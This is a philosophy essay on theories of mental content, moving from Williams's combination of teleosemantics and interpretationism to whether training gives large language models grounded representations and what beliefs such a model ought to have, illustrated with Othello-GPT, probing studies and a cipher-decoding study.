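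Representationalists usually reply that we store a core of beliefs and also count as believing whatever we would readily derive from them. Williams (2021) suggests in *Reply to Critics* that implicit attitudes might be dispositions to represent something explicitly. But being disposed to form a belief is different from already having it. A person who can work out in a few seconds that 17 times 3 is 51 need not have believed it beforehand. Someone who has to picture their kitchen to say whether it contains more than three chairs is harder to classify. Ease of derivation is a matter of degree, so the limit will be vague. This reply also means that representationalists decide which unstored beliefs people have by asking what they would readily think, say and do, which is how Dennett proposes to settle every case.

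Dennett has the opposite problem. He starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational, so he credits them with far too many beliefs. He could use a list of a person's stored beliefs, and of the inferences that person finds easy, to decide which to remove.

### From perception to belief to language

Chalmers observes that theories based on the information a state carries work well for perception but less well for concepts like addition and democracy. Theories based on how a system uses a state do better with abstract concepts, but often leave their content indeterminate. Philosophers have increasingly combined the two. Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, offers an unusually full combination, in which teleosemantics supplies the contents of perception and a version of interpretationism supplies the contents of belief. Williams (2021) summarises it in an article that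 is also called *The Metaphysics of Representation*. In outline:

1. Perceptual and motor states get their content from functions. A perceptual state represents something red if its function is to occur in response to red things, as Neander held. A motor state represents the movement that it has the function of producing.
2. Beliefs and desires come between perception and action. The correct interpretation of them is the one that makes the agent most reasonable, given what it perceives and how it is disposed to act.
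3. Words come last. They get their meanings from conventions that connect sentences with the beliefs people use them to express.

Williams does not extend the simple account of perception to beliefs, because a healthy mind can have beliefs that aren't caused by the facts they represent. A woman may believe, on good evidence, that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, and the wall may fall down overnight. Desires can also go unfulfilled without any malfunction. Someone who wants world peace is likely to be disappointed, but only because they have so little influence. Millikan and Papineau respond to such cases with more elaborate accounts of function. Williams instead adds facts about which beliefs would be justified by given evidence, and which actions would be justified by given beliefs and desires.

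Pautz illustrates the middle step with an early human who has no language. An enemy throws a rock at her and she jumps out of the way. The natural interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and wants to avoid being hit. On a perverse interpretation, she believes the rock is flying away, wants it to hit her, and believes that jumping aside will magically make it turn round. Both sets of beliefs and desires are consistent and would lead her to jump. But she has just seen a rock coming towards her and has good reason to want to avoid pain, so the natural interpretation makes her far more reasonable. It is therefore the correct one on Williams's theory.

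### Karl's banknotes

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops a brief argument of Lewis's that however closely we look at what someone would do in other circumstances, we can't rule out perverse interpretations without appealing to what is reasonable. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. We naturally suppose that he believes the world is much as we take it to be, and that he wants to be rich in it. On the deviant interpretation, Karl believes that he lives in a bubble. Everything within a few hundred miles of him behaves as usual, but beyond that the world is utterly different, or there is nothing at all. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and doesn't care about being rich in an ordinary one.

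We can't tell from Karl's choices which of these interpretations is correct. Suppose that hitting the seesaw gives him an 80% chance of catching the notes, and that being poor has a value of 0 for him in any world. The table gives his credences and values on the supposition that he catches the notes.

| | Credence (ordinary interpretation) | Value | Credence (bubble interpretation) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
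| Rich in an ordinary world | 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rich in a bubble world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Expected value of catching the notes | | 99 | | 99 |

On both interpretations, hitting the seesaw is worth 0.8 × 99 = 79.2 to Karl and leaving it alone is worth 0, so he should hit it. Further evidence won't distinguish the interpretations either, because anything Karl could see would fit an ordinary world and its bubble twin equally well, and so would change his credence in both by the same factor.

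The general result concerns sets of possible worlds that nothing Karl might perceive or do could tell apart. If *c* stands for each such set in turn, the value of an action A is:

value of A = the sum, over every *c*, of (credence in *c* given A) × (value of *c*)

If we shift Karl's credences and values around within a set but keep its total credence and average value the same, he will make all the same choices given the same evidence. The proof relies on a particular theory of rational choice. Williams notes that Lewis's original argument fails on the theory Lewis accepted, but shows how to generalise the argument. If we count distant stars as part of what Karl perceives, his bubble has to be much bigger, but it still has an edge.

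Besides making Karl consistent, the correct interpretation must therefore make him *substantively* rational, which means that his beliefs respond to his evidence and his actions to good reasons. Nothing Karl has seen gives him any reason to think that the world changes completely a few hundred miles away. The bubble interpretation makes him ignore his evidence, so it is wrong.

The two interpretations of Karl predict exactly the same behaviour, so Dennett cannot choose between them by how well they predict. He would have to fall back on his rule that a system has the beliefs it ought to have, and treat that rule as more than a means of making predictions. Siantonas (2023) develops the approach in another direction, proposing that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent is best disposed to know things.

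### Whether the combination inherits its parents' problems

Some problems for teleosemantics become less serious when functions have to explain only perception and movement. It matters less if a frog's visual signal means only *small dark moving thing*, because what the frog believes is a separate question. Williams also doesn't need to find a past success that depended on quarks, since a physicist's beliefs about quarks can get their content from what her evidence makes it reasonable to believe.

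But perceptual content still depends on functions, so Williams accepts that a chance duplicate like Swampman, which has none, would have no perceptual content and no reasons to believe anything. He admits that it is hard to deny that the duplicate's experiences represent things. He says it is equally hard to deny that its experience of red is *supposed* to occur in response to something red, though teleosemantics implies that it isn't. Pautz thinks that a conscious experience of a tomato gives anyone who has it a reason to believe that something round is there, whatever the history of their brain. I find it hard to say who is right without a theory of consciousness, which Williams says he doesn't have.

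Stich's question about the frog also arises at the second step. A rabbit that hears a rustle and runs would be reasonable if it believed that there was a fox in the hedge, or a predator, or just danger. The theory may not be able to choose between these beliefs, though it can rule out the interpretation that the rabbit wants to meet a fox and expects to find one in its burrow.

Chalmers doubts that substantive rationality plays any part in determining what people think. We can easily imagine agents who have no morals and, with a little more trouble, agents who never learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. Williams's theory can allow for the first two kinds of agent, because it only requires the correct interpretation to make an agent as reasonable as its dispositions permit. If someone keeps touching a hot stove, the best interpretation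 may be that they fail to learn. But the theory does rule out unreasonable beliefs, like Karl's bubble, that could never affect what their owner did.

Chalmers also thinks that the theory uses more resources than it needs. If perception can represent one thing as a metre from another, and Karl can use this concept in thought, he can think about something 200 metres away by chaining metres together, even if his bubble is only 100 metres wide. The same method would work for any distance. Williams replies that functions may not give perception such definite concepts. Some deviant relation might match *one metre apart* everywhere Karl and his ancestors ever went, and differ only further away. A perceptual state with the function of responding to one relation would then also have the function of responding to the other. This is much like Fodor's argument about flies and small dark things, so Williams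 is relying on a weakness of teleosemantics to show that he needs the other half of his theory.

Williams's use of norms avoids the regress that Glüer and Wikforss describe, because an agent doesn't have to accept or follow the norms by which the correct interpretation makes sense of it. But it leaves those norms unexplained. Chalmers objects that anyone who hopes to explain content in purely natural terms would also have to explain rationality in those terms. Williams is attracted to a view of Alvin Plantinga's, much like Graham's account of entitlement, on which justified beliefs come from a properly functioning system that reliably produces true ones. This would connect the norms to functions again, but it may be circular. We can't tell whether a system reliably produces true beliefs until we know what its beliefs are about, and on Williams's theory that depends on which beliefs would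 be justified.

Williams at first adopted representationalism's requirement that each belief match a distinct internal state. Pautz objects that this can lead to absurd results. Suppose that throughout an early human's life, one brain state has occurred when she sees a lion and has made her flee. Once, a pebble triggers the state, and it makes her reach for the pebble. The best overall interpretation of the state is still *there is a lion*, so she would briefly believe that a lion was present, though nothing in her experience or behaviour suggested it. Joan's mistake about the small fox was different, because her state R presumably went on to affect her as a belief about a cat would. A teleosemantic theory could avoid the absurd result by requiring the state to still play the role of a belief about lions when the pebble triggers it.

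Williams has since dropped the one-to-one requirement in response to the connectionist twin. He now says we should interpret each creature in the way that suits its internal organisation, assigning contents to word-like parts if it thinks in something like a language and to map-like parts if it thinks in maps. He argues that this still excludes Blockhead, because it has no states like ours for the correct interpretation of us to apply to. That shows that we can't interpret Blockhead the way we interpret ourselves. But a looser kind of interpretation might suit a lookup table, perhaps one that assigns beliefs to the whole machine at once, and the most reasonable interpretation of that kind would presumably give Blockhead many of our beliefs. Williams would have to explain why no such interpretation counts.

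Pautz raises a separate objection to putting language last. He thinks that no human without a language could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth, whatever they experienced or did, and that this is hard to explain if beliefs never get their content from words. Williams argues that such a belief is possible without language. He describes a herder without language who watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and shuts the gate after the eleventh. The herder seems to believe that there are eleven sheep in the pen, and someone with a vastly better memory could do the same with millions. On this view, language matters because it lets people keep records and reason together, and so have thoughts they otherwise couldn't.

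## Whether design or training can give an artificial system functions of its own

Theories that explain content by function usually trace the functions to natural selection or to an animal's own learning. Machines have makers instead, and it is natural to think that a machine's states mean only what its makers or users take them to mean. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*. The sentences in an encyclopedia have it, since they are about things only because of the people who write and read them. A system has *original intentionality* if its states have content in their own right, as most people would say our thoughts do.

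### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett attacked this distinction with the example of an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the machine's coin-testing device into a state, Q, in which it accepts the coin. Some worthless metal slugs also put the device into Q. We call those cases mistakes only because the owners want quarters. Nothing in the device itself makes it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters or slugs.

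Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the machine into the same physical state as a US quarter did, but in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the US quarter is a kind of slug.

Dennett agrees with Millikan that what the device's first acceptance in Panama means depends on why it is there. If the local soft-drink company chose it because it can detect balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and its states acquire a new meaning only once someone notices it is useful and puts it to work. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what Q means.

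John Searle, Fodor and Dretske could accept all of this, because they already thought that artefacts had only derived intentionality. Searle argued that someone who answered messages in Chinese by following a rule book would not thereby understand Chinese, and that the same is true of a computer following a program. Fodor told Dennett that the vending machine was irrelevant, because Searle was right about artefacts like that. Dretske argued that if a computer's symbols mean something only because we say so, their meaning can't help to explain what the computer does. All three thought that people's intentionality was not derived. If a man on another planet sees an animal that looks exactly like a horse but isn't one, they would say there is a fact about whether he believes he is seeing a horse, even if nobody can find out.

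### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett replied with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only by hibernating in a capsule. Nobody can promise to look after the capsule for four hundred years, so the sleeper builds a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. The sleeper can't foresee every problem, so the robot has to make its own plans, learn from its errors and form alliances with other robots. It might spend a century on its own project, or another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

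If no artefact has original intentionality, then this robot has none, however well it plans. Dennett argues that we are in the same position. Richard Dawkins had described animals as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. If the robot's states have only derived content because the sleeper built it as a protector, then ours have only derived content because selection built us to protect our genes. On this view, a shopping list that someone remembers has no more content of its own than one written on paper.

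In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Adams and Aizawa (2006) take Dennett to argue that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that the two kinds don't differ, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. They deny that he establishes any of these claims for thoughts. The second claim also conflicts with the third, since people can't have only the derived kind unless there are two kinds. Adams and Aizawa point out that a shopper uses a shopping list, but our genes don't use any representations we may be born with.

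Dennett saw part of this difficulty. Genes have no thoughts, so it is odd to say that our thoughts borrow their content from genes. He instead traced the content back to natural selection, which represents nothing, and said that if anything deserved to be called original intentionality, it was that of natural selection.

"Derived" seems to have two senses in this answer. The vending machine's state gets its content from what the soft-drink company's staff want and believe, so it depends on states that already have content. If teleosemantics is right, our thoughts come from a process that involved no thoughts, which is how a defender of original intentionality might expect content to begin. Dennett is right that being made for a purpose doesn't stop a system from having content of its own, but it doesn't follow that our thoughts are like the vending machine's states.

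Whether a machine has functions of its own depends on whether its functions come only from its makers' intentions. Dretske told Dennett that people could perhaps create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. If the artefact learned from its surroundings, its states could come to have functions that no engineer had given them. Dennett objected that if learning can do this, selection over many generations should be able to do it too, and that there is no clear moment when learning stops and a state's meaning becomes fixed. Neither objection counts against the idea that learning can give a machine functions. The idea matters much more now than in the 1980s, because engineers no longer write most of what goes on inside an AI system.

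### How a language model is trained

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a network of simple units connected by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It receives text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector. Layer by layer, it updates each vector to reflect the tokens that came before. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that if anything in the model represents the world, it is the model's activations, the patterns of activity that arise while it processes a text.

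In the first stage, *pre-training*, the weights start with random values. The training program gives the model part of an existing text and looks at the probability *p* that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. It then calculates an error, called the loss:

loss = −ln *p*

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and if it gave it 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The program works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight *w* increased slightly, and changes the weight accordingly:

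new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope of the loss for *w*)

With a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The program repeats this procedure, known as gradient descent, over a very large amount of text.

The second stage is *fine-tuning*. In one common method, human reviewers compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its scores serve as rewards for adjusting the model further. The feedback can also be automatic, as when another model rates the answers or a program checks whether the model's code runs correctly.

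### Whether training is selection

In natural selection, variants exist side by side and some leave more copies than others because of what they do. Gradient descent usually works on a single set of weights and calculates the effects of small changes without trying them out. A second difference is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that should reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this second difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes give a system something like a goal and make it possible to distinguish normal from abnormal ways of pursuing it.

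Training seems able to give an artificial system functions of its own. The theories require that a feature be there because of its effects, and training can satisfy this. On average, a weight settles when no small change to it would reduce the loss further, so an explanation of its present value has to mention how it affects the model's predictions. The exception is a weight that makes no difference to the output. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is zero, so it keeps its random starting value. It has no function, because it didn't survive training as a result of anything it does.

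Shea's condition, that a system has learned from feedback to produce a robust outcome, is fairly easy to meet and doesn't require rival variants. A model seems to meet it if it names the right capital however someone words the question, and does so because training rewarded answers like that.

In Garson's stricter theory, a trait's function is an effect that led to the trait being copied or retained in preference to other traits in the same population. The members of the population must also affect one another's chances of being copied or retained, so the hardness of rocks on a beach doesn't have a function merely because hard rocks outlast soft ones.

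Something like this competition can happen inside a network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to add numbers as we do on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first the model memorised answers, so it got all of its training examples right but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 rounds of training it had learned a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. For a time the network contained both ways of producing the same answers, but training then kept the general method and removed the parts that had done the memorising. This is close to what Garson requires, although a small network with one task is weak evidence about large language models.

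Any such function isn't derived merely because engineers chose the loss, since they chose only what would count as an error. They didn't choose the circle, and nobody knew that the network was using one until researchers looked inside. Similarly, the trainer of the pigeon that learned to push a bishop diagonally decided what to reward but not what happened in the pigeon's brain as a result.

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics can explain what a state means in a system that already uses its states as representations, but not how a system comes to use them that way. Dretske's account of the learning period, for example, assumes a creature already organised so that learning can give an indicator a function. If Wu is right, we can't infer from a language model's training alone that it represents anything. We also need evidence about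 how it uses its internal states.

### Text or the world

Even if training gives a model's states functions, those functions might concern only words. Stevan Harnad posed a similar problem for older computer programs by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese using just a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for the vectors in a language model. They say that solving it would not show that a model understands anything or has a mind.

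They answer that a state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions: it carries information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system. They think text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. Most of us also learned what we know about quarks and ancient cities from books, though unlike a model trained only on text, we don't depend on other people's words for everything. For the second condition, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning. If reviewers reward factual accuracy, internal states that help produce true answers persist because of how the world is.

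Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that this is enough. He follows Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that predicting words is a task entirely within language. A model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably learn to continue the text very well, and nothing in the training would distinguish it from a model trained on English. Grindrod accepts that fine-tuning is different, but finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content. He notes that GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on many tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it.

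This objection seems mistaken, because a process could give a system a function even if it contributed little to the system's abilities. The vending machine acquired a new function in Panama through a single decision, without any change to its mechanism. Selection can also give an old structure a new function, as it did with penguins' flippers. If fine-tuning preserves some states from pre-training because they lead to true answers, those states can acquire a function they lacked before. Grindrod's evidence also dates from the period of GPT-3, and Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has since become increasingly central to what models can do.

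Grindrod thinks that a model's words can have meaning because they belong to a language that people already speak, whether or not its internal states have any content. This may well explain why "Paris" in a chatbot's answer refers to Paris, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot has any beliefs about Paris.

A simpler system shows what it can take for training to connect a system's outputs to things in the world. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank's neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit and not of something else. The network's wiring can't be what does, since the same network could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation if it had been trained on other data. The bank answers by citing the network's training, in which programmers took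 millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted the network until its scores matched the assessors'.

Cappelen and Dever hold that the content of such a system depends partly on facts outside it. But the history they describe leaves unclear which facts those are. The training rewarded the network for agreeing with the assessors, not for predicting who would repay their loans. If the assessors were too hard on some applicants, a network that copied their harshness would have had a lower error than a fairer one. So its function may be to indicate what an assessor would have said.

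Human feedback on a language model raises the same doubt, because it rewards answers that reviewers like. Iwan Williams (not the Williams who combined teleosemantics with interpretationism) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that fine-tuning can still depend on facts about the world. When reviewers reject an answer for being false, its falsity helps to cause the change in the model. This argument is reasonable for questions that reviewers can check. Where they can't, fine-tuning doesn't depend on the facts in this way, and it may favour answers that merely sound right.

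Iwan Williams contrasts this with pre-training. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. If a model's task is to name the capital, "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer, but if its task is to predict what people write, "Warsaw" is still right. The loss shows why. Suppose that 95 in 100 sentences about the Polish capital still say Warsaw and 5 say Kraków:

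| Probability the model gives Warsaw | Probability it gives Kraków | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.85 |

Pre-training would push the model strongly towards the probabilities in the top row, although the bottom row is closer to the truth.

### Whether prediction needs a map

A model might still represent the world in order to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook. If so, training could select states because they track the world, even though it rewards only prediction.

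Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but it learned to suggest legal moves. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a separate program for reading information from a model's activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activations that seemed to stand for a square, the model's suggestions changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using the information and not merely carrying it.

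Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in such cases. But Othello may be too easy a case, since the board position follows from the moves and the rules, whereas the location of Tokyo doesn't follow from the rules of any language. A model that tracks the board position tracks a structure in its text, and it is debatable whether it thereby represents anything beyond the text.

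Iwan Williams considers cases of this second kind. Researchers have found that a model's activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and its activations for places somewhat like the places on a map. But the statistics of language also reflect the world, so the model may be relying only on patterns of words. Larger models may also produce more matches by accident. Landau and Keren report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that when Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many apparent similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared.

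Following Shea, Iwan Williams asks for evidence that a model exploits the match, which requires its later processing to respond to the relations between its activations. In one experiment he cites, Merullo and colleagues found a vector that shifted a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but the rest suggest that the model uses a relation between countries and capitals.

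The model's success must also depend on how well its activations match the world. Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations for a city away from those that matched its true coordinates, and the models became much worse at identifying its country. This looks like evidence of a map, but Iwan Williams thinks the models' success should depend on giving probable answers rather than true ones, because neither had learned from human feedback. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the rival explanation.

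He proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on its activations matching countries' real capitals or matching how often words occur together. The word "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word patterns instead, and see which change helps the model more.

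All of these experiments used models from before 2025, including BERT, Llama-2 and GPT-Neo, some of which had no fine-tuning from human feedback. They show what learning to predict text can produce, but they can't settle what longer and more varied training does. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, bodily movements and the results of actions together. Training keeps some of a robot's internal states because they help it act successfully, so it is hard to argue that the functions of those states concern only text. Attaching a text model to a robot with a separate controller would not have the same effect, because it wouldn't change what the text model's states were selected for.

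They also warn that a model's contents may not match human concepts. Its training may have favoured states that track some feature of the world we have no word for. That seems likely if content depends on selection, because language models are selected so differently from us. A mismatch would also make it harder to say what a model believes, even if we were sure it believed something.

### Copies, accidents and new jobs

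Companies run many copies of the same trained model at once. A copy has never been through training itself, but it has its weights because training shaped the original's, much as a newborn rabbit has its ears because selection favoured such ears in its ancestors. On a historical theory of function, the copy should therefore inherit the original's functions.

A network that had the same weights by chance would be different. Initial weights are random, so a network could in principle start out identical to a fully trained model. This is extremely unlikely, since even a toy network with 100 weights of 16 bits each has about 10⁴⁸¹ possible settings. Such a network would be like Swampman, who, as Landau and Keren point out, could acquire content on Shea's theory by learning from feedback. But a chatbot's weights usually stay the same while people use it, so the network might never learn anything.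 It could still acquire functions if its owners kept it running because its answers were useful. Those functions would depend on what its owners wanted, like those of the vending machine in Panama.

The untrained network and its trained twin would give exactly the same answers to every question. A historical theory implies that only the trained twin's answers come from states with content. Anyone who finds this absurd has the same reason to reject the theory as someone who is sure that Swampman has beliefs. Dennett's 1981 account would treat the two networks alike.

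People also use models for jobs that nobody trained them to do. Suppose that a school uses a general language model to sort essays by difficulty. Sorting essays is now a function of the whole system, because the school chose the system for that job. But the school knows nothing about the model's internal states, so it can't have assigned a function to each of them. The states presumably keep the functions that training gave them, and the new job depends on those functions, just as detecting balboas depended on a device built to detect quarters. If the school then fine-tuned the model on teachers' ratings, some of its states could acquire the new function directly.

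Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a few worked examples in a prompt might also give a model temporary functions, because the examples set a standard of correctness for the answers that follow. This is harder to accept, because setting a standard does not give the model a history of success, even though examples can change how it responds without changing its weights. Shea's condition would be easier to meet if someone corrected the model several times during a conversation and it adjusted its answers, though it would normally lose what it had learned when the conversation ended.

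### Whether anything is at stake

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the comparison between training and evolution fails because a language model loses nothing when it gets a capital wrong, whereas a frog that keeps snapping at shadows goes hungry. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had to feed and flee, but training selects language models for producing adequate language. On his view, a model only borrows its connection with the world from the people who rate its answers. A cat stalking a mouse has a connection with the mouse that matters to the cat and needs no words. Children have this kind of connection with cats before they learn the word "cat", but he holds that language models never have it.

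This argument combines two points, that people stand between the model and the world and that the model has no needs. A sniffer dog helps to separate them. Its handler gives it a treat for sitting when it smells explosives. The dog has no need to find explosives, and its reward depends entirely on a person's judgement. Yet on Dretske's account, the state that makes the dog sit means that there are explosives nearby, because the handler's rewards gave that state control of the dog's behaviour on account of its indicating explosives. So getting feedback from a person doesn't seem to prevent a state from being about the world.

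The dog wants the treat, and a model has no obvious equivalent, since the "reward" in its training is only a number that determines how its weights change. But neither Garson's theory nor Shea's requires a thing with a function to need anything. Giving the model needs also wouldn't help much. Dennett's robot has to find energy or it will stop working, but it is hard to believe that connecting a chatbot to a battery it had to keep charged would make its states mean something.

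Cojocariu could answer that the battery leaves out experience, since he thinks organisms achieve grounding by encountering the world and caring about it. His objection is therefore partly about consciousness. Neander and Papineau, who hold that Swampman could be conscious without having states about anything, would deny that experience gives states their content.

The lack of needs may matter more to whether a model has beliefs. On Papineau's theory, beliefs get their content by helping to satisfy desires, so a system without desires could have states that carry information about Paris but no beliefs about it. A model needn't feel hunger to have desires in this sense, because Papineau allows learning from rewards to determine what a desire is for. It would need internal states that direct its behaviour towards some result and that training kept because they produced that result. Finding a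 state that stands for a square on an Othello board doesn't show that a model has desires of this kind.

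## What a language model ought to believe, given its training environment

If a language model has no desires, then on Papineau's theory it has no beliefs either. We can still ask which beliefs it ought to have if it has any, because Dennett's method starts from that question. The method depends on what a system can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it. For a language model, the obvious candidates are, respectively, the prompt and any tools it can use, its training objective, and its training data.

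### Senses, needs and a biography

The closest thing a model has to perception is its prompt. The text arrives as tokens rather than letters, so some plain facts about it are hard to detect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. Such a model may receive the word in pieces, for example as D, EEP, SEE and K.

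It is also unclear what a prompt exposes a model to. A man who watches someone load a gun ought to know that it is loaded. But if a user types that a gun is not loaded, the model has only read a sentence about the gun. It ought to believe that the user wrote this, but how far it should believe the user is a separate question. Tools help somewhat, although a search engine mostly supplies more sentences. A model that runs a program and reads the output is closer to observing the result directly. Tools also differ between products, so two models with identical weights may need different beliefs about today's news.

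A language model normally stops learning about the world when its training ends. Suppose a minister was in office at that point, and ministers have a 20% chance of leaving in any year. Two years later, a model without a search tool ought to have a credence of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that the minister is still in office. But it can only make this correction if the prompt indicates the date.

A language model's biography is also odd because it consists almost entirely of what people wrote. Dennett treated false beliefs as exceptions that need a special history, but false statements are common in training data and often appear alongside their denials. A person with this biography would have encountered nearly every opinion.

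Dennett's appeal to a system's needs is the part of his account that fits language models worst. He had no belief about the ratio of spectacles to trousers in a room because it didn't matter to him. But almost any fact might matter for predicting text, since someone may have written about it, and so might any popular mistake or misspelling. Relevance to a model's needs therefore rules out very little.

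Different stages of training also suggest different needs. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that training first favours plausible text and then text that people like, and that neither stage directly rewards truth. A later stage may reward answers that pass a test. So a model needs to know first what people write, then what reviewers prefer, and then which answers pass the test. Once people are using it, its weights usually stay fixed and it isn't penalised for errors, so in this sense it no longer needs to know anything.

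### Predicting a common mistake

Suppose that 70% of the texts on some question state a falsehood, for example that a certain herbal tea cures colds, and that the other 30% correctly deny it. If a model gives the falsehood a probability of *q*, its expected loss in pre-training is:

expected loss = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.7, the expected loss is about 0.61. If the model instead gives the falsehood a probability of 0.01 because the tea doesn't work, the expected loss is about 3.23. The loss is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so prediction alone rewards modelling what people write, as with the moved Polish capital.

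If a model accurately forecasts a 0.7 probability that a text will describe a tea as effective, it doesn't follow that the model ought to have a credence of 0.7 that the tea works. Similarly, a historian may know that most medieval physicians recommended bleeding their patients, and predict that the next manuscript will recommend it too, without believing that bleeding works.

The same texts can support a very different credence about the tea. Suppose that the 70% all repeat one newspaper article, while the 30% report three separate clinical trials. Suppose also that the article and the trials each had a 4 in 5 chance of being right, independently of one another, and that the odds were even beforehand. The article multiplies the odds that the tea works by 4, and each trial divides them by 4. The odds that it doesn't work are therefore:

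(4 × 4 × 4)/4 = 16 to 1

A model that made good use of its training data would have a credence of about 0.94 that the tea does not work, and would still expect most people to write that it does.

Defenders of language models often reply that modelling the facts helps to predict text. It does in this example, because a text's context helps to predict how it ends. A text that begins by describing how doctors divided 400 patients into two groups will probably end differently from one that begins by mentioning somebody's grandmother. A model that could always tell the trial reports from the rest would reduce its loss from 0.61 almost to zero. Some state that tracks whether the tea works would also help the model predict the results of a new trial.

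Knowing a fact helps a language model predict text when people who get the fact wrong make different mistakes. People who multiply 23 by 12 correctly all write 276, while those who get it wrong write many different numbers, so the best single prediction is the true answer. Facts also help when they have many consequences that people record separately. A bridge collapse, for example, affects timetables, insurance claims and local news. Facts help much less when everyone makes the same mistake and nothing else in the text reveals the error. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other things it has learned, because the date is connected with so little else.

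So we can't infer a model's beliefs directly from its training objective. Grindrod similarly argues that a model trained to predict words may still capture their meanings, since the vectors it learns have proved useful for many other tasks involving word meaning.

### Ciphers and base rates

The training objective may be a better guide to a model's mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used what they called the *teleological approach*, which predicts a system's abilities from the problem it has adapted to solve. They borrowed the method from the study of animals and human cognition. For example, Clark's nutcrackers live on thousands of seeds that they bury each year, so we would expect them to have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Experiments have found that they do. For the language models of the time, McCoy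 and colleagues took the problem to be predicting the next word of internet text using a neural network.

"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Each message has only one right answer, which anyone can find by counting back through the alphabet. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

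GPT-4 was also much better at decoding messages with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts. It correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Tokenization probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a list of 1,000 single-token words.

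McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, though they don't claim the model carries out the calculation. Suppose a model's imperfect reading of a cipher favours the correct but strange answer over an ordinary sentence by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times more common in text. The odds are then 20 to 100, so the correct answer has a probability of only 1/6. If the model read the cipher well enough to favour the correct answer by 1,000 to 1, that probability would be about 0.91 with the same base rates.

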